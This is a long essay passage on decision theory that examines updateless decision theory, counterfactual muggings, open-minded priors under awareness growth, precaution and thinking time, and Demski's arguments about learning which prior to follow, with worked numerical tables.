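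The timing of Omega's prediction also matters. Suppose the agent makes its commitment on Monday and Omega tosses the coin on Tuesday. If Omega also makes its prediction on Tuesday, the commitment can influence the prediction, and a promise to pay is worth $4,950. If Omega made its prediction on Sunday, a causal reasoner considers Monday too late for a promise to bring in the $10,000. Since the promise still has an even chance of costing $100, the causal reasoner expects it to lose $50 and doesn't make it, while an evidential reasoner still does.

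| Situation on Monday | Value of promising to pay, for a causal reasoner | Value of promising to pay, for an evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Omega will predict and toss the coin on Tuesday | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Omega predicted on Sunday and will toss the coin on Tuesday | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| Omega predicted on Sunday, and the agent knows the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

A causal reasoner will therefore exempt predictions made before Monday from its blanket commitment. If two Omegas gave it the same speech on Wednesday, it could pay one and refuse the other because they had examined it at different times, whereas an updateless agent would pay both. Schmied thinks the exemption hardly matters for people, because nobody has been modelling them closely enough before they commit. That seems right for most people, but the same reason wouldn't apply to an agent whose predictor had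 a copy of it from the start.

Schwarz makes a different objection, that nobody knows which commitments will be beneficial. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, recommend committing in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, in case one ever faces it. Schwarz imagines a second game, *Newcomb's Revenge*, which also has a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, but a demon has put $1 million in the opaque one only if she expected the agent to take *both* boxes in the original problem.

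| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictions are always right and the agent will face just one of the games, committing to take one box is worthwhile only if the probability of the original problem is at least slightly over one half. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that this condition is easy to meet, because people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their characters, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday trust may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. The commenter is more convincing about the hitchhiker, since ordinary experience gives some idea of how often reliability is rewarded. Experience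 gives much less guidance about games that nobody has imagined.

### If nobody thought about it beforehand

Nesov's original agent made no commitment, and Demski and a sceptic argued at length on LessWrong about whether that matters. The sceptic agreed that an agent should commit to paying in future muggings, but argued that this agent hadn't committed and so needed some reason to act as though it had. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box will probably find $1 million in it, whereas in the mugging, an agent that has seen tails keeps $100 by acting as if it had never committed.

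Demski replied that the purpose of decision theory is to guide later choices, so anyone thinking about the mugging now is already thinking ahead. From that position both results are possible, and a policy of paying does better on average. A causal or evidential decision theorist who uses its present expectations to pick the best rule for its future choices will favour an updateless one. If it instead picks the rule that will look best to each future self at the time, it gets its old rule back, and Demski considers that argument circular.

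The sceptic also argued that relying on the average was circular, because it includes the world where the coin landed heads, and the two of them disagreed about whether that world should count after tails. He then described a case with higher stakes, in which Omega asks for the agent's hand after tails and would have saved the agent's life after heads. Demski thought this could still be a good deal, much as people accept an injury to save someone who would have done the same for them.

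Demski's main reply was that agents don't appear from nothing to face a single problem. Evolution or a designer produces them, and he saw no difference in principle between that process and thinking ahead. A designer who doesn't know how the coin will land has reason to build an agent that pays. Only a designer who already knew the result, and acted on it, would build one that refuses. An agent might refuse to pay in a few muggings before learning better. In a true one-off, where the agent had no chance to learn anything beforehand, Demski would not call either paying or refusing irrational.

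This reply helps if the designer gave the agent a general rule for dealing with predictors, or if evolution gave it a habit of honouring bargains it would have accepted. It helps less if nobody's earlier work was relevant to the problem. When Demski granted that an agent could reasonably refuse a finite number of muggings, the sceptic answered that, for an agent mugged only once, this sounded like permission not to pay. He also denied that an agent in a one-off case must have learned nothing, because it could have watched others face the problem or heard about it from someone trustworthy. Demski also warned that many details of his argument break down for agents with limited computing power, and said this had made him pessimistic about theories like UDT.

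A different game eventually persuaded the sceptic to be updateless. In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way. A causal reasoner that updates and has made no commitment refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing. An evidential reasoner may pay, if it regards its payment as evidence of what it would have done after the other result. The agent making the choice bears the loss, so nobody can dismiss it as imaginary winnings. But it doesn't follow that the same agent should pay in the original mugging, where it gets nothing in return after tails.

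### Acts, policies and conflict within an agent

The dispute might disappear if the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill thinks that functional decision theory addresses a different question from causal and evidential decision theory, and so isn't their rival. Demski reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann sees UDT as the evidential standard applied to policies instead of acts. Cole Wyeth goes further and wants theories of actions, policies and agents to be separate fields. Schwarz similarly allows that an engineer might have good reason to build an agent that refuses blackmail, but insists that a person facing blackmail should pay.

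This *compatibilist* view explains why people who agree on all the payoffs still misunderstand each other. But the agent facing Omega must hand over the money or keep it, and knowing that each choice is correct by a different standard isn't enough for it to decide. The choice also doesn't depend only on whether one evaluates acts or policies, since an agent that compares policies after updating on tails also keeps the money. The compatibilist still has to say which beliefs to use when evaluating policies, which is what the updateful and updateless theorists were arguing about.

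Demski objects that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other. He draws on how the parts of an animal work together. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. To make this precise, he suggests checking whether some other set of choices would be better, judged from at least one of the agent's decision-points, and no worse judged from any of the others. If so, the agent is in conflict with itself.

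The updateful agent fails this test in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because its heads self and its tails self would each be $9,900 better off if both paid. Eve fails it too, since at every stage she would prefer taking no apple to taking all of it. Her case shows that refusing to judge sequences of choices, as Arntzenius and colleagues do, has a real drawback. But the test doesn't determine where she should stop, because taking one more piece is always an improvement.

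The test doesn't settle the original mugging. Omega asks only an agent that has seen tails, and by that agent's beliefs nothing is better than refusing. Including the agent's earlier self doesn't change the result, because the earlier self would prefer paying and the later self prefers refusing, so neither policy is an improvement for both. Demski offers the test as only one way of defining conflict, and a stricter definition might rule out any disagreement between an earlier self and a later one. But the trader who had never heard of predictors had no earlier opinion of Omega's game, so her refusal didn't contradict one.

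## Revising the starting beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind

The trader had no opinion of Omega's game before she met it, but she can still ask what her opinion should have been. Macé, Clifton and Kollin based a decision rule on that question in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Their rule deals with *awareness growth*, which happens when someone first conceives of a possibility that was missing from her beliefs. For example, a player's awareness grows when she discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game.

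Suppose an agent commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that would have led it to commit differently. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the possibility and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* one revises its prior to include the possibility, then follows the policy it should have adopted at the start. Macé and colleagues compare the two because AI systems may face this problem in a stand-off. Whoever commits first can make the other side back down, so a system may have reason to commit before it has thought of everything that matters, such as what the other side regards as fair.

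### Possibilities with no probability

Thinking that something is very unlikely is different from never having thought of it. Grant and Quiggin (2006) illustrate this in *Learning and Discovery* with a simplified story from atomic physics. A researcher fires a beam of electrons at a thin sheet of metal and expects the sheet either to let the electrons through or to absorb them. Instead it gives off gamma rays, a possibility he has never considered.

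If the researcher had given gamma rays a probability of one in a thousand, he could update in the usual way and become nearly certain of them. But he divided all his probability between passage and absorption. Updating removes the possibilities that an observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It cannot add a new possibility, so he has to draw up a new list.

He could do this by treating the gamma rays as an unexplained quirk and leaving his other beliefs alone, or by revising his ideas about the atom so that they predict the rays. Grant and Quiggin find the deeper revision more satisfactory, but the rules of probability don't require it. Reserving some probability in advance for "something I haven't thought of" wouldn't have helped much. It might have made him more cautious, but he would still have to decide how much of that probability to give to gamma rays.

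Policies can have the same gap. A closed-minded trader who wants to keep to her original policy will find no entry in it for Omega's offer, because she never listed that possibility. Macé and colleagues point out that even an existing entry can be useless if the agent learns of a rule that makes the planned action impossible.

They don't consider this a serious problem for closed-minded agents, which could be open-minded in just these cases or follow whichever workable policy is closest to the original. But the second option requires a way to measure closeness, and it isn't obvious whether giving Omega $100 is more like paying a debt, which the trader's policy presumably favours, or giving money to a swindler.

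### Deciding as one should have from the start

An agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the moment from which it decided to be updateless. The new prior covers everything the agent can now conceive of.

Revising the starting beliefs is different from updating. When the trader hears Omega's speech, she adds the possibility of predictors to her starting beliefs and asks how likely she should have thought they were before Omega arrived. She doesn't then treat Omega's presence as evidence that raises that probability. If she also thinks of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing, she gives him a probability in the same way.

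Macé and colleagues combine open-minded priors with a rule they call *ex-ante optimal*, which selects the policy that was best beforehand. Each time the agent's awareness grows, it revises its prior, compares the policies still available to it, and switches to the best one. A policy is available if it is consistent with everything the agent has done so far. For example, a driver who has thrown away her steering wheel can no longer adopt a policy of swerving.

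Under this rule, the trader should pay in the counterfactual mugging, if we leave No-mega aside. She rebuilds her prior to account for the possibility of the game, but uses the result of the toss only to look up what her policy requires.

This makes it fairly clear what the better decision-maker shouldn't know. She can conceive of everything the agent now can, but she hasn't made the agent's observations. Her beliefs resemble Meacham's ur-priors, the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence, except that they change whenever the agent thinks of something new.

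The account is less clear for mathematical facts. Suppose Omega tells the trader about the bet on the trillionth digit of pi and shows her a proof that the digit is odd. She then needs the probability she should have assigned to the digit being odd before she saw the proof. One half seems right for a remote digit of pi, but for many mathematical statements no probability is as obvious. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to later work.

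### Chicken with a predictor who may be crazy

Macé and colleagues test their rule on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare the other by driving on. Alice plays against a predictor who knows exactly how she will respond to each of his moves. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers. Her payoffs in the relevant outcomes are as follows.

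| Predictor's move | Alice's move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Dare | 0 |
| Dare | Swerve | −1 |
| Dare | Dare | −10 |

If the predictor swerves, Alice does best by daring, so her policy only has to specify what she does if he dares. A normal predictor dares if he foresees that she would then swerve, and swerves if he foresees that she would dare regardless. An updateful Alice who sees him dare prefers losing 1 to losing 10, so she swerves. The predictor foresees this and dares, and she gets −1. An updateless Alice who always dares makes him swerve and gets 0.

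Now suppose the predictor may be "crazy", meaning that he will dare whatever Alice's policy is. He needn't be irrational. He might simply prefer a crash to backing down, or he might have dared because he wrongly expected her to swerve. Let p be the prior probability that he is crazy. Alice's two policies are then worth:

- always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p
- swerve if he dares: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

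Swerving is the better policy when −1 is greater than −10p, which means when p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice begins the game without having thought of crazy predictors. In effect she takes p to be zero, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects the predictor to swerve. Instead he dares, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. She hasn't moved yet, so she can still follow either policy. She asks what p should have been at the start and compares the policies again.

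| Revised prior p | Value of always daring | Value of swerving if he dares | What open-minded Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

A closed-minded Alice dares in both cases, because she still evaluates her policy as though crazy predictors did not exist. At p = 0.5 this is a bad policy, since she loses 5 points on average when she could have lost only 1.

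The result at p = 0.05 is harder to accept. If Alice's policy is always to dare, a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. The man driving at her must therefore be crazy, and if she follows her policy she will certainly crash and lose 10. She dares for the same reason the trader pays after tails. Most of the predictors she might have met would have swerved, and she counts those cases even though she now knows she isn't in one. An updateful Alice would swerve after any dare, whatever the value of p.

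What Alice does also depends on which new possibility comes to mind. Macé and colleagues note that she might instead have concluded that the predictor had swerved and her senses had deceived her. If that were the only possibility she added, she would have no reason to abandon her policy of daring.

A normal predictor can also anticipate Alice's awareness growth. If it foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She therefore loses 1 point against a normal predictor too if her policy is to swerve, and others can exploit her open-mindedness.

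### Choosing the new probability

Alice's choice depends entirely on p, which the definition of open-minded priors doesn't determine. She might use the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each hypothesis. With one normal type of predictor and one crazy type, p is 1/2 and she should swerve. But if she distinguishes ten types of normal predictor, perhaps by temperament, the same principle gives the crazy type a probability of 1/11, and she should dare.

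Macé and colleagues mention indifference only as a simple illustration. They think Alice would do better to consider what kinds of evolutionary process could have shaped her opponents, and how often each would produce someone who dares regardless. This is more sensible but difficult to do fairly after the event, because Alice has just watched a predictor dare and has to estimate how common such people are without letting that observation influence her.

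They also discuss *reverse Bayesianism*, an idea they trace to work by Karni and Vierø, among others. It requires a person who conceives of something new to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old, mutually exclusive possibilities. Suppose someone expects a parcel on Monday with probability 0.6 and on Tuesday with probability 0.4. It then occurs to her that the courier might lose the parcel, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. She should divide the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, which gives 0.48 for Monday and 0.32 for Tuesday. If she later learns that the courier has not lost the parcel, ordinary updating takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4.

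Reverse Bayesianism works well for the trader. The thought that predictors might exist gives her no reason to favour heads over tails, so the two remain equally likely in her revised prior.

Mahtani, along with Steele and Stefánsson, denies that this can be a general rule, because thinking of something new can give a person reason to change the relative probabilities of her old possibilities. Suppose, in the parcel example, that the recipient realises Monday might be a public holiday, which she had never considered. She puts the chance of a holiday at 0.25, and she is sure that a parcel held up by a holiday would come on Tuesday. Monday's probability is now 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and Tuesday's is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.55. Tuesday has become more likely than Monday, although she has learned no new fact about her parcel.

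Grant and Quiggin's model helps to explain why the two cases differ. They call something an *implicit belief* if a person has never considered it but her probabilities depend on its being true. The recipient implicitly believed that Monday was an ordinary working day. When she drops that assumption, she has to lower only Monday's probability. She also implicitly believed that the parcel would arrive, but dropping that assumption lowers the probabilities of both days by the same proportion.

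Grant and Quiggin prove that a person can keep using her old probabilities if whatever she learns about newly discovered matters is statistically independent of the old ones. But she can't check whether two things are independent until she has thought of both. She can therefore apply reverse Bayesianism only after considering whether the new possibility affects the old comparison, which already requires her to use her judgement about the particular case.

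Even when the old ratios should stay the same, reverse Bayesianism does not determine the probability of the new possibility. The recipient could have put the chance of a lost parcel at 0.02 or 0.5 and still kept the probabilities of Monday and Tuesday in the same ratio. Reverse Bayesianism does not help Alice, because she began with only one type of predictor and so has no ratio to preserve.

A complete solution would be a procedure that assigns a prior to any set of possibilities, perhaps by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. Macé and colleagues expect that such a procedure would often require too much computation. They would also like agents to be able to revise their priors if they discover better principles for setting them, though they aren't sure that such principles exist. Demski uses "open-minded" in a wider sense that covers other ways of revising a prior.

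### Keeping options open

An agent that knows its list of possibilities is incomplete can prepare by keeping more options open. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. Someone who prefers flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and may consider two sets combined better than either alone.

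Ahn and Sarver, who build on this work, give the example of a diner who doesn't yet know whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely, and values the dish she turns out to want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two dishes is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to her. A restaurant that serves both dishes is worth 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 to keep the choice open.

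This diner can name both of the moods she is preparing for. Nehring (1999) connects the preference for flexibility with contingencies that people expect but can't foresee. Someone may value extra options because she suspects that her preferences will change, even if she can't yet describe why. Without that suspicion, she wouldn't have this reason to value them. Ahn and Sarver also consider an agent who completely overlooks some of her later tastes. For example, a diner who was sure she would want steak would pay nothing extra for a restaurant that also served salad.

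Keeping options open can also hurt an agent when others respond to it. Suppose an updateful Alice can visibly throw away her steering wheel before the predictor moves. A normal predictor will dare if she keeps the wheel and swerve if she throws it away, so losing the option of swerving improves her result from −1 to 0. She therefore has reason to prefer fewer options, which Kreps's condition rules out.

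If the predictor is crazy, Alice gets −10 instead of −1 by throwing away the wheel. If she has thought of crazy predictors, she will compare −10p with −1 and keep the wheel if p is above 1/10. Otherwise, she will see no reason to keep it. By the time a predictor dares and the possibility occurs to her, she can no longer adopt a policy of swerving, and an open-minded prior can't help her.

### Expecting to be surprised

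Grant and Quiggin show that in a standard logical model of knowledge, a person can't know that she hasn't thought of everything. In such a model, someone knows a statement if it is true in every situation she considers possible. She can't express a statement about a possibility she hasn't thought of, so she can't know that the statement is true.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, argue that she can reach the conclusion by induction instead. She has often come across possibilities she had never considered, so she can reasonably expect this to happen again. She can also see that other people overlook things obvious to her, and infer that she probably overlooks things too.

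Another paper by Grant and Quiggin, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), is about how such a person should act. A manager is considering a project with a known benefit and a known minor hazard. The project may instead have a serious hazard, which she hasn't thought of but which a study would reveal. Suppose the benefit is 10, the minor hazard would do 10 in damage, the serious hazard would do 60, and the study costs 1. Half of all such projects have the minor hazard and half have the serious one, and either hazard has an even chance of causing its damage.

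| Plan | Manager's own estimate | Average result with the serious hazard included |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 5 | −7.5 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless a serious hazard appears | 4 | 1.5 |

She expects to approve the project whatever the study reveals, so she estimates that the study would only add a cost. Carrying out the study is actually the best plan, but only someone who already knows about the serious hazard could calculate this.

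Grant and Quiggin propose that the manager follow a version of the *precautionary principle*, which advises caution when people do not fully understand what an action might do. In its strong form, the principle rules out every plan that might turn out worse than the status quo because of something unforeseen. The manager would then reject the project without studying it, because she might pay 1 for a study and end up rejecting the project anyway. They therefore suggest a modified form that allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. Under this form, she can pay for the study and reject the project if a serious hazard appears, in which case she loses only 1.

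The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, because every course involves some risk. Grant and Quiggin respond by applying their version only when the agent has a secure option, such as keeping the status quo, whose consequences she understands. In *Monochrome swans*, Quiggin (2014) gives a related reason for avoiding poorly understood hazards, which is that nobody can set a limit on the loss in advance.

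Grant and Quiggin suggest thinking of such a rule as advice from someone who understands the whole problem to someone who can follow the rule but couldn't work it out. This is a useful variation on the better decision-maker, because the manager can follow the advice before she learns about the hazard. But her only reason for accepting it is that unforeseen things have gone wrong before. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that this gives her no definite probability of a surprise, so she can't calculate whether a study is worth its price.

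Caution can also work badly against someone who predicts it. Swerving is the secure option in Chicken because Alice never loses more than 1 by doing it. But if only 5 per cent of predictors are crazy, she loses 0.5 on average by always daring. A normal predictor dares because he foresees that a cautious Alice will swerve, whereas the hazards of the manager's project don't depend on how cautious the manager is.

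In their earlier paper, Grant and Quiggin also doubt that a sensible person would follow one plan for her whole life. They think she would more plausibly deal with each new problem as she discovers it, maximising expected value within that problem. They argue that this is the best strategy if the things she hasn't considered are independent of the things she has considered, and if her attitude to risk doesn't depend on how much money she has. This is a reasonable way to handle discoveries, but the trader would still have to decide whether to evaluate Omega's game from before the toss or after it.

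### Thinking for longer

People can discover a new possibility without learning new facts. Grant and Quiggin describe an economist trying to explain economic growth with a fixed set of data. He notices that Hong Kong did much better than his model predicts, which leads him to consider openness to trade. The relevant figures were already in his data, but he hadn't thought to use them.

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West (2026) treats unawareness in general as a shortage of this sort of thinking. One of his examples is a campaign to persuade people to stop eating beef. Someone may know that many people who give up beef will eat more meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie they provide. If she has never put these facts together, she may not realise that the campaign could increase the total time animals spend on factory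 farms.

West's model estimates the risk that further thought would reverse a decision in this way. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better one action is than another. West assumes that a rational agent can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower v, since an agent that expected its estimate to fall should lower it already. Let R be the variance of the estimate the agent would reach after unlimited thought, as judged from its present position. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then gives:

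Probability that the preferred action changes ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

Suppose v is 3. The probability of a reversal could be as high as 1/2 if R is 9, but is at most 1/10 if R is 1 and at most 1/101 if R is 0.09. The agent can therefore keep thinking until the risk is low enough, then act.

To use the formula, the agent has to estimate R. West proposes basing this on how much the agent's estimate v has changed so far. He expects people to think of the most important considerations early, so later ones usually change v less and less. If a late consideration changes v by a surprising amount, the agent should increase R and keep thinking.

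Chess programs already do something similar. West describes a search by Stockfish, a leading program, in which the preferred move changed in the sixteenth round and changed back in the eighteenth. The program kept searching until the twentieth round, when the same move had come out best three times in a row.

The comparison with chess also shows where the model is weakest. The rules of chess determine every possible continuation, so a program with unlimited time would overlook nothing. But the researcher with the metal sheet may have been unable to get from his theory of the atom to the idea of gamma rays, however long he thought. West treats missing information as a separate problem from the one he is trying to solve, and accepts that an agent's best estimate may still be very inaccurate.

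He also admits that when people consider things in order of importance, they rely on their own judgment of what is important. Someone choosing between two research projects will consider last which one her friend Bob finds more exciting. That is sensible, but Bob's preference could turn out to matter most if he later becomes an influential politician. And if an agent keeps thinking of things that greatly change its estimates, R will stay large and the agent will get little reassurance from the formula.

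Thinking longer doesn't always help an updateless agent. In the bet on the digit of pi, an agent that thinks for long enough will compute the digit, and West's model gives it no reason to stop before then. Alice doesn't run that risk by thinking longer about the kinds of predictor she might meet, and she may well think of the crazy ones before the game begins. But if a predictor dares for some reason she has still overlooked, she will again have to decide how likely she should have thought that reason was.

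## Learning which starting beliefs to follow

Macé and colleagues let an agent change its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent may also need to change its prior because of what it has observed, even if it had thought of every possibility from the start. His reason is that an agent that never updates may be unable to learn what kind of world it lives in.

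### The same coin every week

Demski's first case begins like the ordinary counterfactual mugging, and an updateless agent pays after tails. A week later Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same toss, and it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

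UDT pays every week because, by the prior, each payment adds $4,950 to the value of the policy before discounting. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values each extra dollar equally. He also discounts later dollars to keep the total finite. If a dollar loses 1 per cent of its value with each week of delay, paying for ever is worth $4,950 / 0.01 = $495,000 by the prior, and refusing for ever is worth nothing. Paying only in some weeks is worth an amount in between.

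Nothing the agent hears in later weeks changes this calculation, because it already knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails and set that fact aside. Yet Demski expects many people who would pay at first to lose confidence. After a hundred weeks, they have paid $10,000 to benefit a world they have always known isn't the real one. For anyone who would still pay, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, so that the payments benefit a world that contradicts arithmetic.

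This is weak evidence against UDT. Omega could have asked in the first week for a standing order of $100 a week, and someone who thought the first payment sensible would have no obvious reason to refuse. Losing confidence later may be a weakness, like impatience. Demski has a stronger argument, about how the agent got its prior.

### What the agent must already know

Theorists who claim that UDT pays Omega usually assume that the agent's prior matches the problem. The problem description often leaves the prior out. Omega announces that the coin landed tails, and the theorist infers a prior in which heads and tails were equally likely. Demski thinks this step deserves study in its own right, because no real agent starts with a prior that describes only Omega's game.

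A more realistic agent has existed for some time, learned a fair amount about the world, and seen enough evidence to be confident that it is now playing Omega's game. Some versions of Newcomb's problem supply this evidence by adding that people have watched Omega for years and never seen it make a mistake.

This is enough for an updateful agent, but UDT needs more because it judges policies by the prior, where possibilities the agent has since ruled out still count. UDT will pay Omega only if none of those possibilities gives it a strong enough reason to refuse, and Demski considers it implausible that none would.

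### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives probability 1/2 each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour and pay R dollars to anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails.

| Policy on Earth | Value if the agent lives on Earth | Value if it lives in Lizard World | Value by the prior |
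|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | $0 | R | 0.5R |

UDT refuses whenever R is more than $4,950. Seeing that it is on Earth makes no difference to the agent's choice, because the lizards are running their own counterfactual mugging, in which a policy of refusing on Earth earns the reward in Lizard World.

Other lizards might reward sillier behaviour by paying R to people who would leave a $20 note lying on a pavement on Earth. At the same odds, a UDT agent leaves the note there whenever R is more than $20.

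A probability of 1/2 for Lizard World is absurd, but a smaller one only means that the reward R must be larger for UDT to refuse Omega. If the probability is ε, UDT refuses when εR is greater than (1 − ε) × $4,950. At one in a million, R has to exceed about $4.95 billion. An agent that sets an upper limit on how good any outcome can be may therefore dismiss sufficiently improbable lizards. Lizards who reward opposite behaviour also partly cancel each other out, though there is little reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

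The agent can't easily avoid the problem by leaving strange worlds out of its prior, because it can't learn that it lives in a world its prior excludes. Theorists often start from Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every computable world, and more to those that a short program can generate. Demski argues that UDT with such a broad prior will probably end up obeying some kind of imaginary lizards. An updateful agent stops counting the lizards' rewards once it has good evidence that it is on Earth, although it may still count rewards that no observation can rule out, such as those in an afterlife.

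UDT responds to evidence in many cases, as it did with the urn. It agrees with an updateful theory whenever the agent's behaviour in one world has no effect on what happens in another. UDT fails to learn when its prior links different worlds, for example when lizards reward people for what they would do on Earth.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski defines two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would reach by updating on everything it has observed up to time n.

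*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be best according to its original prior as well as each updated version of it.

*Eventual Learning* requires the agent at time t to follow UDT with Pₙ as its prior, where n = f(t) and f(t) increases without limit. The agent can lag behind its evidence but must eventually take in every observation. For example, an agent with a ten-week delay judges its policies by the beliefs it would have had ten weeks ago if it had updated normally. During the first ten weeks, it uses P₀.

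When Omega uses a single coin, the agent should pay in every later week according to P₀, but refuse in every later week according to P₁, which already includes the news of tails. No agent can do both, so no agent with this prior can satisfy Learning-UDT in this game. Under Eventual Learning, the agent with a ten-week delay pays ten times, losing $1,000, then stops paying when it starts using beliefs that include tails.

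Now suppose Omega tosses a fresh coin each week. After heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails that week. The agent's beliefs from ten weeks ago don't include the result of the latest toss, so the agent pays. An agent that always pays also satisfies Learning-UDT, because every Pₙ gives the later tosses even odds and so recommends paying when they land tails.

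| Agent or condition | Same coin every week | Fresh coin every week |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with the original prior | Pays for ever | Pays after every tails |
| Updateful agent | Refuses | Refuses |
| Eventual Learning with a ten-week delay | Pays ten times, then refuses | Pays after every tails |
| Learning-UDT | No agent can satisfy it | An agent that always pays satisfies it |

Eventual Learning doesn't set a maximum speed. If f(t) = t, the agent uses everything it knows, including the latest toss, so it is updateful. Demski has a slower rate in mind. At that rate, an agent that keeps meeting new coins comes to understand the game and pays.

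A delay automatically separates the rules of a game from its latest result when an agent has met Omega many times, because the agent learned the rules long ago and the result only recently. But this works only if the problem recurs, and Demski claims only that an agent will eventually understand problems similar to those it has already faced often enough. The trader who meets Omega once hears the rules and the result on the same day, so whatever delay she chooses, the beliefs she follows will include both or neither.

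Demski uses Eventual Learning to show how UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but he doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it. He leaves open whether some prior could be rich enough for an agent to learn about problems like the mugging and still let UDT satisfy Learning-UDT. A commenter on the essay thinks an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning eventually means giving up its ties to worlds that didn't come about. The commenter would remain updateless about physical facts but learn about logical ones.

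### Good reasons and reasons in the prior

Demski uses an imaginary critic to state the main objection to his view. UDT does what is best in the agent's own world unless its prior contains a good reason to do otherwise, and a learning rule makes the agent ignore that reason. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of 1/2 and R is $10,000. By the prior, refusing Omega is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475, so an agent that learns to ignore the lizards gives up $2,525.

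The agent could instead start with a prior that limits the links between worlds. The critic replies that the agent would be deluded unless reality contained the same limit. Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World. He compares the limit to the assumption in learning theory that the world contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this, but exploring isn't rational for an agent that might be killed by it, so theorists may need the assumption to study learning at all. The comparison justifies the limit as a simplification, but doesn't show that a real agent would lose nothing by adopting it. Demski also suggests that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links at a time, which might limit the links without a further assumption.

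The critic adds that an updating agent would want to redesign itself to be updateless. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would keep its own design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results of this kind for several versions of the theory.

His main reply is that a reason found in the prior is a good reason only if the prior is a good one. In a textbook problem, the prior is good because the author says so. The critic answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because by its own calculations no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski thinks this holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can believe that Bob knows more than she does about tomorrow's weather without knowing what he expects. The usual way to express her trust is

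P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

where P_A gives Alice's probabilities and P_B gives Bob's. If Alice learns that Bob's probability for rain is 0.8, hers becomes 0.8 as well.

The critic points out that Alice can treat Bob's opinion as one more observation and plan for it beforehand, so she doesn't need to replace her prior. But she would then have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have, and his beliefs may be at least as complicated as hers. Simply adopting his beliefs might take less computation. Demski accepts this as one reason for updating, but worries that it leaves UDT as the ideal, from which agents depart only because they lack computing power.

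He therefore offers another argument, which assumes that engineers know exactly what people value and can build a UDT system that pursues it. They still have to give the system a prior. If the prior is too broad, the system will make sacrifices for worlds people don't believe in, and if it already includes too many facts, the system will turn down bargains people would approve of. The critic recommends using humanity's own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is, so the system would have to find out.

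Suppose the engineers have narrowed the choice to prior A, which rules out Lizard World, and prior B, which gives it a probability of 1/2. The lizards pay $20,000 if the system would refuse muggings on Earth regardless of which prior people turn out to hold. An equal mixture of A and B gives Lizard World a probability of 1/4. Under the mixture, refusing is worth 0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000, while paying is worth 0.75 × $4,950, or about $3,713. A system that permanently keeps the mixture as its prior will therefore refuse Omega even after it discovers that people hold A. Under A, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. In Demski's version, following the mixture leads to a catastrophe by the standards of the right prior. Even his critic agrees that the system should update on which prior is right.

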